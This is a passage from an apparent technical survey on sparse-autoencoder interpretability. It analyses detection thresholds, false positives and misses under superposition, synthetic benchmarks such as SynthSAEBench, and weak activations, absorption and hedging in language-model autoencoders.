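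Guo and colleagues derive this formula, and their trained networks follow it when wide enough. Cowsik and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form. When r is far below p, interference overwhelms the signal and the loss stays near p/3, the loss of a network that always outputs zero. When r is well above p, the loss falls to the order of p²/r, ignoring the logarithm, whereas a linear network's loss falls only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

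The approximation overstates the threshold at moderate sizes. In the running example (d = 1,000, m = 10,000, p = 0.004), with magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ = 0.115. The formula for τ gives 0.38, but minimising the loss numerically gives τ = 0.29 and g = 1.48. With these values, the network's loss is 85% lower than that of always outputting zero, compared with 10% lower for a linear network. Although the reconstruction is good, the detection is poor when counted by firings, because the network makes about 54 false positives per input and misses 12 of the 40 active features.

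These results depend on the loss being a squared error. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a network with 100 features on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. That network multiplies every active output by about 0.81 instead of increasing it. The paper attributes this to interference, since smaller outputs leak less into the inactive features.

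### Replacing ReLU with a jump

No published study seems to have replaced the ReLU in this model with a jump, or to have varied θ directly and counted the errors. But the simplified loss indicates what a jump should do, because the network's target is the true magnitude of each feature. The earlier balance condition for JumpReLU therefore applies, with no penalty and all other features correct. For evenly spread magnitudes, that condition gave a threshold of 0.42.

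| Output function | Threshold on the projection | False positives | Misses out of 40 | Loss, as a share of always outputting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the best bias and scale | 0.29 | 54 | 12 | 14.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 1.2 | 17 | 13.5% |

The jump reduces the loss by only about 7% but removes nearly all the false positives. ReLU's false positives are mostly tiny, so raising its threshold would remove little error from them and would shrink every correct activation. A jump avoids this shrinkage. In the pentagon, a jump at the earlier threshold of 0.31 would cut the squared error from 0.016 to 0.010. Both calculations keep the directions fixed, and a network trained with a jump might arrange them differently.

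The small gain in loss agrees with a more general result. Cowsik and colleagues prove that any function that acts on each value separately, or only selects which values to keep, leaves a loss of at least the order of p²/r. Even if the features present were identified perfectly, interference would still distort their magnitudes. Changing the activation function can therefore reduce the loss by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors. They argue that most of the error comes from these inaccurate magnitudes rather than from misidentified features, so neither gating nor keeping only the largest values can remove it.

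That argument holds in the limit of small σ, but the running example is not close to that limit. About two thirds of the jump's remaining loss comes from missing weak features, and only a sixth comes from noise on the magnitudes it detects. Detection can also change greatly when the loss changes only by a constant factor, as when false positives drop from 54 to about one.

The closest thing to a study of thresholds in this model is a mathematical paper, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, by Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026). They use the same ReLU formula but require only that the output be positive for the active features and no others, where every active feature has magnitude 1. They set the threshold at the average interference plus half the feature's squared length. For evenly arranged unit directions that sum to zero, this is 1/2 − k/m, just below the midpoint.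 They prove that this threshold recovers the right features on nearly all random inputs if k is well below d/ln m.

A guarantee that holds for every possible input allows far fewer active features, only about √d. In the running example, the limit would be at most 17 even if all overlaps were the same size, an arrangement that may not exist for these dimensions.

### Dropped features and unequal frequencies

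The symmetric picture also fails when the network is too narrow. Guo and colleagues trained networks of varying width on 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, more features had directions of substantial length, until all of them did.

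The transition occurs at a width of k ln(m/k), up to a constant factor. At smaller widths, storing every feature would cause more error through interference than it would prevent. In the running example, k ln(m/k) is about 220 dimensions, while detecting every feature of magnitude 1 without error takes about 1,960. A network may therefore store features at widths where a single threshold can't reliably detect them. A feature that the network has dropped contributes nothing to x, so no threshold can recover it.

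A feature's bias also depends on its frequency. Guo and colleagues made some features moderately more frequent than others and found that, after training, the frequent ones had more room, less interference and a weaker negative bias. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar effect in the pentagon. When they made one of its five features more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it much rarer, the network stopped representing it and stored the others as two opposite pairs. This fits the earlier argument that rare and crowded features need higher thresholds, but in these networks rarity itself leads to crowding.

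### Superposition without a threshold

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a version of the model with neither ReLU nor a bias. The output function instead raises each value to an odd power q, such as 3. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but reduces one of 0.3 to 0.027, so it suppresses weak interference without a sharp cutoff. Feature magnitudes are equally likely to be positive or negative, so an overlap between features can cause error whatever its sign.

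Their theorem bounds how much the network can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. If there are more than d^q features, then up to constants,

min(p d^q, d p^(1/q)) ≤ best reduction ≤ min(p d^q, d).

The limit of d on the right also requires a condition on the distribution of magnitudes, which a normal distribution satisfies. Without superposition, the best reduction is on the order of pd. If p is below 1/d^q, both bounds give p d^q, as if the network had d^q dimensions instead of d. With cubing and 10 dimensions, that would be on the order of 1,000 features.

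At this level of sparsity, an average input activates at most one of those d^q features. For denser inputs, the bounds leave a gap, and the paper's experiments with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions don't settle what happens there. The proof of the lower bound relies on a special algebraic arrangement of directions, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find it. The result supports the general idea that suppressing small values makes superposition worthwhile, but it doesn't directly show where to set θ.

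### From the toy decoder to an autoencoder

The decoder in these networks does the same job as a sparse autoencoder's encoder, but under easier conditions. Training compares its output with the true feature magnitudes, so a false positive always increases the loss, whereas in an autoencoder a false positive can reduce the loss when other latents are wrong, as shown earlier. An autoencoder may also have too few latents, or latents that point in the wrong directions. The toy results are therefore closer to a best case for sparse autoencoders than to a prediction of how they will perform.

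Letting the network learn its geometry matters a great deal in two dimensions, where it produces opposite pairs and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are at least partly peculiar to their model. Learning the geometry makes little difference in large networks with equally frequent, independent features. In the running example, the best possible arrangement lowers σ by only about 5% compared with random directions, so the threshold results for large networks should carry over reasonably well to a fixed dictionary with similar overlaps.

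*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a setup closer to that of an autoencoder. It fixes random feature directions and trains a matrix between the storing and reading steps and a bias before the ReLU. But the network still learns from the correct outputs and does not have to find the feature directions itself.

The choice of geometry matters more when features are correlated. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, the output for "Christmas" is only 0.2 when the word appears alone, because the bias has to keep that output inactive in passages that contain related words but not "Christmas". An autoencoder trained on activations like these would have to learn both the overlapping directions and a suitable threshold for them without seeing which words were present.

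## Detection errors on synthetic data with known features

Nobody can count false positives in a language model, so some researchers build synthetic activations from features they choose, train autoencoders on those activations, and check each firing against the features actually present.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

The largest study of this kind is *SynthSAEBench*. Its standard data set has m = 16,384 features in d = 768 dimensions and produces each activation as follows:

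1. It draws one normally distributed number per feature, with mild correlations between features. Feature i is active if its number exceeds a cut-off that gives it the intended frequency. Frequencies fall from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
2. It gives each active feature a magnitude. The average magnitude is 5.0 for the most common feature and 4.0 for the rarest, and the spread differs between features, with a standard deviation of around 0.5.
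3. It applies a hierarchy to about two thirds of the features. A child feature ("golden retriever") can be active only if its parent ("dog") is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
4. It adds up the active directions, weighted by their magnitudes, and adds a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active, with magnitudes of about 4.7. The formula for random directions then gives an interference scale σ of about 0.97, so the reading for a present feature is almost five σ above that for an absent one, compared with exactly five in the running example. The directions are close to random, since a feature's nearest neighbour overlaps it by only about 0.15. The data differ from the earlier calculations mainly in having unequal feature frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy.

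The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. At least 12,288 features therefore have no latent of their own. Their activity still interferes with every reading, and there is no correct latent to explain that activity. The earlier balance condition predicts lower thresholds and more false positives here.

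The benchmark matches each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction. It then computes the latent's precision, recall and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and averages each metric over all latents. Average recall covers only features matched to a latent, so features without one don't count as missed.

### How well the latents detect their features

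*SynthSAEBench* compared five kinds of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting.

| Autoencoder | How it chooses the active latents | Detection | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each also reconstruct the input on their own | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK | Largest activations across a batch | Intermediate | Intermediate |
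| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | Intermediate, slightly below BatchTopK at high L0 | Intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | One latent at a time, each fitted to what remains | Poor | Best |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Every positive pre-activation | Poor | Poor |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.88 means that 12% of firings are false and that latents miss 12% of their features' occurrences. As L0 rose, recall rose and precision fell. The theory predicts this trade-off for a threshold that moves while the weights stay fixed, but it also appeared here, where every L0 required a new autoencoder with its own directions.

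Some of these errors are avoidable despite the interference. *SynthSAEBench* also trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true labels. A probe computes a dot product and compares it with a cut-off, just as a single latent does. The cut-off was the one that gave the highest F1 among 499 candidates. The probes' mean precision was 98.0%, their mean recall was 96.8%, and their mean F1 was 0.974, compared with an F1 of about 0.94 for the best threshold in the running example. The probes may do better because they can use directions that suppress the most common features, and because a parent's presence is evidence for its children.

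So one reading per feature and one threshold are enough to detect these features well. The autoencoders must have learned worse directions, worse thresholds, or both. Retuning each trained latent's threshold against the true labels while keeping its direction fixed would separate the two causes, but the benchmark's experiments do not include this step.

As in the running example, high accuracy per decision still allows many errors. The probes made the right decision 99.984% of the time, but with 4,096 features to decide on for each input, they averaged about two errors for every three inputs.

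### A separate threshold for each latent

JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar F1 scores. This is surprising if features need different thresholds, because after training BatchTopK uses a single fixed threshold for the whole dictionary.

By the error-minimising formula, a single shared threshold should add little error on this data. The best threshold is about 3.1 for a feature present on 4% of inputs and about 3.5 for one present on 0.4%, and the benchmark's frequency rule puts most of the 4,096 most common features between these two frequencies. BatchTopK can also adjust individual latents through their encoder biases, though this shifts their magnitudes. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence against separate thresholds. A fairer test would use features that differ much more in crowding, because the benchmark's directions are all about equally crowded.

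*SynthSAEBench* does not explain JumpReLU's small disadvantage at high L0. On Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, *Sparse but Wrong* found that JumpReLU autoencoders with a high L0 were much better than BatchTopK ones when a classifier used a few of their latents to recognise labelled properties.

JumpReLU was also sensitive to its initial values. The February 2026 preprint of *SynthSAEBench* starts the threshold at 0.5, not the 1.0 mentioned earlier. When the threshold and the length of the latents' directions both started at 0.1, a common default, about 200 of the 4,096 latents died during training. A dead latent misses every occurrence of its feature. Starting both values at 0.5 prevented most of these failures, and a different auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents reduced them further. The preprint gives no firm explanation. The balance condition can't explain the failures either, because it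 describes where a threshold settles and doesn't determine whether the latent stays alive long enough to reach that point.

### More interference in fewer dimensions

*SynthSAEBench* varied the interference directly by keeping the 16,384 features and changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The earlier formulas predict a large effect. For a feature of magnitude 4.7 that is present on 0.4% of inputs, they predict the following performance from a latent with the error-minimising threshold.

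| Dimensions | σ | Magnitude in units of σ | Predicted precision | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 75% | 28% |
| 768 | 0.97 | 4.8 | 95% | 90% |
| 1,536 | 0.69 | 6.9 | over 99% | over 99% |

The experiment fixed L0 at 25 instead of letting the latents stop firing. At 256 dimensions, a threshold that makes a latent fire exactly as often as its feature occurs would give precision and recall of about 48% each.

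As the number of dimensions fell, four of the five kinds of autoencoder explained less of the activations' variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its F1 got worse and its directions aligned less well with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* describes this as overfitting "superposition noise".

Matching pursuit finds the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the activation, subtracts that projection, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made a fixed number of selections. If the directions have length 1, each selection reduces the squared error by the square of the projection, whether or not the feature is present. The reconstruction loss therefore never penalizes a false positive.

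Such false selections also reduce the error more when there are fewer dimensions. If the remainder points in a random direction and the dictionary has 4,096 random directions, the best match removes about 0.9% of the remaining squared error in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Ten false selections in a row would remove about 8% of the error in 1,536 dimensions and about 40% in 256. Training can then turn the dictionary's directions away from the features and towards whatever best fits these remainders.

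A one-pass encoder has less opportunity to do this. It computes every pre-activation from the full activation, so when interference makes an absent feature's latent fire, the latent's output repeats content that other latents already reconstruct. If those latents are correct, the false positive increases the reconstruction error.

This is a reason for caution about the earlier argument for subtracting features already found. In approximate message passing, subtraction lowers σ because the dictionary is known and complete. When the autoencoder must learn its dictionary with one latent for every four features, the extra passes give it more ways to reduce the error without finding the features. *SynthSAEBench* suggests this may be partly why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat.

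### Denser and weaker features

Another experiment multiplied all firing frequencies by a common factor and scaled L0 to match, for example to 12.5 when features were half as frequent. The ranking of the architectures stayed broadly the same. The best threshold θ should rise with feature density, but this prediction is still untested on this data because the reported scores do not include the thresholds that the autoencoders learned.

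The results on weak features are clearer. Widening the spread of each feature's magnitudes lowered detection F1 for every architecture, even though the learned directions moved closer to the true ones. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the lower F1 to the additional weak activations, which are hard to tell apart from interference. This agrees with the earlier calculation for features at half strength.

Stronger correlations between features lowered F1 only slightly. They raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, an exception the preprint attributes to dead latents. Interference and hierarchy probably matter more on this data. But the correlations are random, so they don't reproduce the pattern in Prieto and colleagues' word networks, where features that occur together also have overlapping directions.

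### How a wrong firing rate changes the directions

A badly placed threshold trades one kind of detection error for the other. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that during training it can also make the latents' directions less accurate.

Its simplest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, so they don't interfere. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, which makes the true L0 2. The fifth feature tends to occur with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Another started from this correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 and moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the fifth feature's direction. This component was negative when the fifth feature instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present. When the features were uncorrelated, the directions stayed correct.

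The paper's proof uses an example with two perpendicular features of magnitude 1, where only one latent may fire on each input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. If both latents have the correct directions, every joint occurrence leaves a squared error of 1, and the average loss is 0.40. Tilting latent 1 by 32 degrees towards feature 2 raises its error from 0 to 0.28 when feature 1 is alone, but lowers its error on joint occurrences from 1 to 0.11. The average loss drops to 0.15, so training favours the incorrect, tilted direction.

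The tilted latent is also a worse detector. Although the two features don't overlap, it would have a pre-activation of 0.53 on an input containing only feature 2. The tilt causes this response, which a threshold now has to filter out.

A threshold that is too high causes the same problem as an L0 limit that is too low. Some latents that should fire don't, so their features remain in the reconstruction error, and the latents that do fire are trained to reduce that error. If the missing features are independent of a latent's own feature, their average contribution to the error is the same whether or not the latent fires, and the decoder bias can absorb it. If they tend to occur with the latent's feature, training shifts the latent's direction towards them. This shift causes false positives, in addition to the activations missed because of the high threshold.

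*Sparse but Wrong* reports a larger experiment with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built by hand from the true directions. A researcher comparing reconstruction errors at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

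The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. Many latents were still wrong at the end of training when L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11, but the autoencoder recovered the features when L0 fell from 20 to 11. This suggests starting with low thresholds and raising them, as the original JumpReLU method does. In *SynthSAEBench*, however, a starting threshold that was too low left more latents dead. Both findings can be true, because a starting threshold of 0.5 is still low compared with magnitudes of 4 to 5.

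*Sparse but Wrong* also repeated the experiment with JumpReLU, and L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The balance condition predicts such a plateau when present and absent features are well separated, because few pre-activations then lie near the threshold and moving it hardly changes L0. This is an easy case because the features are perpendicular.

Only one version of the larger experiment includes interference. It puts the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so every direction overlaps slightly with many others. The metric is the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should be low when latents don't mix features. This average was still lowest near the true L0. The experiment reports no precision or recall, so it supports the claim about directions but not the predicted error rates.

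This setting also has far fewer features per dimension than the running example (1.25 instead of 10), and a much larger share of them is active at once (22% instead of 0.4%). Having fewer features per dimension makes it much more helpful to read along a better direction than v_i. If all magnitudes are 1, reading along v_i with random feature directions would give σ = 0.52, whereas the best possible encoder could reduce it to about 0.24.

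### Opposite features on one latent

Small networks often store two features in exactly opposite directions, and an ordinary autoencoder needs one latent for each. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a single latent with two thresholds. If g is the gate's pre-activation, the latent gives a positive output when g > δ⁺, a negative output when g < −δ⁻, and zero in between. As in other gated autoencoders, the thresholds don't shrink the output.

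On synthetic data with such two-sided features, this autoencoder matched an ordinary gated one that had twice as many latents. The normal approximation gives no reason to expect worse detection. If the running example's 10,000 features formed 5,000 opposite pairs, 5,000 two-sided latents would still make 10,000 threshold comparisons, so the expected number of false positives would not change. The result bears on how many latents a dictionary needs but doesn't settle where to set their thresholds.

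Neither design can detect both members of a pair at once, because the activation carries only their difference. If features were independent and had the running example's density, an average of 0.08 pairs per input would have both members active, or about one pair every 12 inputs. Pairs of mutually exclusive features, such as pressure too high and pressure too low, would not have this problem.

A single threshold can replace the two. Adding (δ⁻ − δ⁺)/2 to the gate's bias and using (δ⁺ + δ⁻)/2 as the threshold on both sides gives exactly the same firings. Wieciech and colleagues now recommend this simpler version.

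Two of their results on real activations test the earlier account of how gates learn. Without the auxiliary reconstruction, 98% of the latents died on the language model Pythia-1B, and L0 fell to about 2, as that account predicts. On another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full-width autoencoder sometimes collapsed and reconstructed the activations worse than a constant would. The collapse began at the step when the thresholds, frozen for the first 18% of training, were unfrozen. Runs that reset the thresholds of dead latents did not collapse.

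### Noise added before the threshold

The earlier example of JumpReLU missing its target L0 came from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which adds random noise to the pre-activations. It uses autoencoders with 2,048 latents on 512-dimensional activations from the first layer of a small language model. These data contain no planted features, so the study can't measure false positives or misses. It can show whether a learned threshold still reaches its target L0 of 256, and whether the same latents fire when a token passes through the encoder twice with fresh noise.

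| Initial standard deviation of the noise | L0 | Variance explained | Active latents shared by two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 92% | all |
| 0.05 | 270 | 78% | about 83% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% | about 84% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% | about 71% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% | about 48% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% | about 42% |

The target-L0 loss kept the firing rate steady up to a noise level of 0.14, but not at higher noise levels. The rise to 331 before the drop to 203 and 122 does not fit any simple prediction.

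At the lowest noise level, TopK kept only about 45% of its active latents from one pass to the next, compared with 83% for JumpReLU. TopK selects the 256 largest pre-activations. In a TopK autoencoder trained without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest was only 0.0001, so a very small disturbance can change which latents fire. With a fixed threshold, such a disturbance changes a latent's state only if its own pre-activation is close to its threshold.

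Added noise is a poor substitute for interference because it is independent across latents, differs on every pass, and cannot be accounted for by other latents. Interference is the same whenever the same activation is encoded, and it affects many latents in a related way because it comes from features that other latents may be representing correctly. The noise experiment therefore does not test the balance condition's predictions about interference.

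## Weak activations in language-model autoencoders

For a few features of a language model, such as Arabic script, we can tell from the text whether the feature should be present. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used such features to measure how often a latent's weak activations are correct.

### Precision at different activation strengths

The team trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model. One of the autoencoder's 4,096 latents responded to Arabic script. For each token, the team estimated how much more likely it was in Arabic text than in text overall, and they broke down the latent's activations by strength. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among those above 5 on the autoencoder's scale. Interpretability papers usually call this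 share specificity, though the statistical term is precision.

Even the weakest activations, with a precision of 25%, raise the odds of Arabic script about 250-fold, because the script is so rare. Adding a threshold of 5 after training would raise the latent's precision from 81% to 98%, but it would also set the latent to zero on every Arabic token where its activation is below 5.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their three autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, again with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active per token. They examined four latents with simple interpretations, including the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. Such concepts can't be defined by a list of characters, so they had Claude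 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text).

Strong activations all matched the proposed interpretation well, and the match became looser as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent responded weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

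Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of weak activations. The strength of an activation may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, the label may be slightly wrong, or other features may interfere. They are not very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They also report that setting small activations to zero can improve precision without increasing reconstruction error much, as one would expect if many of those activations were false positives.

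*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, treats weak activations as a more serious problem. It argues that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are irrelevant to the bridge, so naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The two positions are compatible, since weak activations can make up most of a latent's firings while contributing little to the model's output. But every firing matters, however weak, to someone who uses the latent as a detector.

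The weak examples are related to the bridge, but this isn't evidence against interference. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents whose directions lie closest to the bridge latent's include ones for other places in San Francisco, so a mention of one of those places could activate the bridge latent through overlap alone.

### JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B

Neither of these autoencoders had a separate threshold to remove weak activations. In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared three designs that do select which latents may fire: JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders. They trained each design with about 131,000 latents on three kinds of activation at three depths of Gemma 2 9B. To measure quality, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next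 token.

At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently did less damage than the gated design, and about the same as TopK or slightly less. JumpReLU therefore makes better use of a given number of firings, but its firings may not be correct more often, because a wrong latent can also improve a reconstruction if the dictionary lacks the right one.

JumpReLU and TopK also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. These made up less than 0.06% of all latents, or at most 78 in one autoencoder, but a latent that fires so often has a large effect on L0. Together, 78 such latents would contribute about 8 or more to L0, which was below 100 for every autoencoder in this comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser autoencoders.

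Five human raters judged 405 randomly chosen latents without a fixed answer key. For each latent, they saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly represented one thing. The three designs received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If about 70% of answers were "yes", the 95% margin of error on the difference between two designs would be about 11 percentage points.

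The automated test covered 1,000 latents from each autoencoder. Google's model Gemini Flash generated an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of the same passages. The predictions correlated slightly more strongly with the true activations for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders. The correlation was much weaker for an autoencoder with random weights, although the average correlation was clearly above zero.

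### Shrinkage and ratings in the gated study

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked a similar question about the ordinary ReLU design in their earlier study of gated autoencoders. At many places in the language models they tested, the gated autoencoder needed only half as many active latents for an equally good reconstruction, even though the ordinary one had 50% more latents in total. The missing firings could have been false positives that the gate removed or correct firings that it lost, and L0, which only counts active latents, doesn't distinguish between them.

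The shrinkage results don't settle this either. On a one-layer model, ordinary autoencoders shrank their reconstructions more as the L1 penalty increased, while gated ones again showed almost no shrinkage. But the measure, γ, depends only on the scale of the reconstruction. If we pick any set of latents and choose the values that best fit the activation, the reconstruction is the activation's projection onto the space those latents span. In that case γ is exactly 1, whether or not we picked the right latents.

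The study also included a blinded rating experiment on 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters looked for an explanation that fitted especially the strongest activations. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that gated latents are at least comparable to ordinary ones. The results slightly favour the gated design, but they provide little evidence about weak activations, because raters were not asked to focus on them.

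### Why these ratings don't count false positives

A rating uses examples on which the latent fired, so it can estimate the latent's precision, but only if the examples are a fair sample of its firings. Suppose 90% of a latent's firings fall in the lowest tenth of its activation range, and that 25% of these firings and 98% of the rest are correct. The latent's precision is then 32%, but a rater who sees equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the range will find 91% of them correct.

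Explanations create a further problem because the rater derives the label from the firings. If a latent fires on both bridges and monuments, the rater can call it a landmark latent, and the wrong firings no longer count as errors. If the rater keeps the narrower label, correct firings can be counted as errors. The rater doesn't compare the latent with a feature known to be present or absent in the language model in either case.

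In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to distrust high scores in particular. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, common quality metrics and automated explanations couldn't be used to tell the two apart. A random model has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the input token, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain. The Anthropic team had seen such latents in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and most of the others had no clear meaning.

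The JumpReLU study's control instead paired a trained language model with a random, untrained autoencoder, and scores dropped sharply. Together, the two controls suggest that automated scores rise when an autoencoder fits its data, whether or not those data contain anything the language model has learned.

### Missed activations

Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a sample of everything the latent should have fired on. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring it rigorously at scale. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a latent may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it should not fire on everything the label covers. As a basic check, they used a very easy case, the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent fired strongly on all of them and had the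 highest average activation of any latent.

The one-layer study had a text-based score for each concept, so it could detect both kinds of error. The correlation between this score and a latent's activation drops when the latent fires without the concept and when it fails to fire on the concept.

| Latent | Correlation | A likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The score missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation |
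| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents fired on some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent fired on the first part of characters split into two tokens |
| Base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits | 0.38 | The score also covered other codes, which had a latent of their own |

Much of the apparent error came from the score or from assuming that one latent should cover the whole concept. For DNA, the researchers inspected examples where the latent and the score disagreed, and the latent was right in all but two of the cases they displayed. The Arabic latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fired instead. Lowering the threshold would probably not have been the right fix for these misses.

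### Removing the other latents' contributions

To test whether interference caused a particular weak firing, we can subtract the other active latents' contributions from the activation and read the latent's direction again. In the running example (d = 1,000, m = 10,000, p = 0.004, σ = 0.2), suppose two latents each have a reading of 0.75, the first because its feature is weakly present and the second through interference alone. If the other latents are correct, the subtraction leaves the first reading at 0.75 and reduces the second to 0.

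Real dictionaries are incomplete, so some interference remains. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If the missing 35% in the running example came from features without a latent, the second reading would still have a spread of about 0.12, compared with 0.20 before the subtraction. That is small enough to separate most cases at 0.75, but too large to distinguish weak presence at 0.1 from absence.

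The test needs no labels, but it can't identify every other cause of a weak or missing activation. Four of these causes should have their own tests.

### A broader concept than the label

A latent's activations may look wrong when the researcher has described its feature too narrowly. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Because it responded to division by zero and invalid inputs as well, they concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. Someone who had labelled it a typo detector would have counted the division by zero as a false positive and the English misspelling as a missed activation.

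Useful test examples therefore separate the narrow label from a broader one. If the broader label is right, the latent should also fire on new examples that fit it but share few other features with the originals. Interference depends on those other features, so it should change when the surrounding text changes. An activation that reflects the broader label should also remain after subtracting the other latents.

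Experiments that force a latent to a high value are less useful for interpreting weak activations. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error latent to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code, which supports the label for strong activations. To test the label for weak ones, we would have to set only those to zero and check whether the model's predictions change in a way that fits it.

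### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs that the general one should cover. A latent for dogs might fire on every breed except golden retrievers, which have their own latent.

A sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions g and c, both with magnitude 1. With correct latents, a golden retriever activates both, and the L0 penalty is 2λ. But the retriever latent's decoder direction can instead point along g + c, so that it reconstructs both features by itself. The dog latent's encoder direction is then g − c, so its activation is 1 for other dogs and 0 for a golden retriever. The reconstruction is just as good, but only one latent fires on each input with a golden retriever, which lowers the penalty by λ.

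The pre-activations on missed inputs distinguish absorption from a threshold that is too high. At θ = 0.72 in the running example, interference causes the latent to miss 8% of its feature's occurrences, and more than 90% of those misses have readings between 0.5 and 0.72. With full absorption, the readings would centre on 0, and about 96% would be below 0.5. The misses would also occur with the same specific latent every time.

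Interference may limit absorption. The vector g − c is longer than g, so the dog latent's interference scale rises from 0.20 to 0.28. If dogs appear on 0.4% of inputs, its error-minimising threshold then rises from 0.72 to 0.94, and the latent also misses many of the other dogs. A partial shift of the reading direction would add less error, so absorption in a real autoencoder need not be complete.

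### Hedging

Hedging is the mixing of correlated features discussed earlier in connection with *Sparse but Wrong*. It can happen when an autoencoder has too few latents or when too few of them are active. In the two-feature example, the tilted latent has an activation of 0.53 when only the second feature is present.

Subtracting the other latents can't reliably identify hedging. If the second feature has a correct latent, the subtraction removes the 0.53 whether it comes from hedging or interference. A better test is to estimate the feature's direction from labelled examples, such as by training a classifier on the model's activations, and compare it with the latent's decoder direction. If the decoder direction leans towards the second feature and the independent estimate doesn't, the autoencoder has introduced the overlap. The labelled examples must include each feature without the other,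 or the classifier will learn the same mixture.

A second test is to retrain the autoencoder with more latents or a higher L0, which should reduce hedging but won't change the overlap between the model's own directions. Extra latents could make absorption worse, though, because they add specific latents that can take over from general ones. A weak firing that disappears in a wider autoencoder is therefore evidence of hedging only if the latent still fires on the rest of its feature's occurrences.

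### Latents that fire on many tokens

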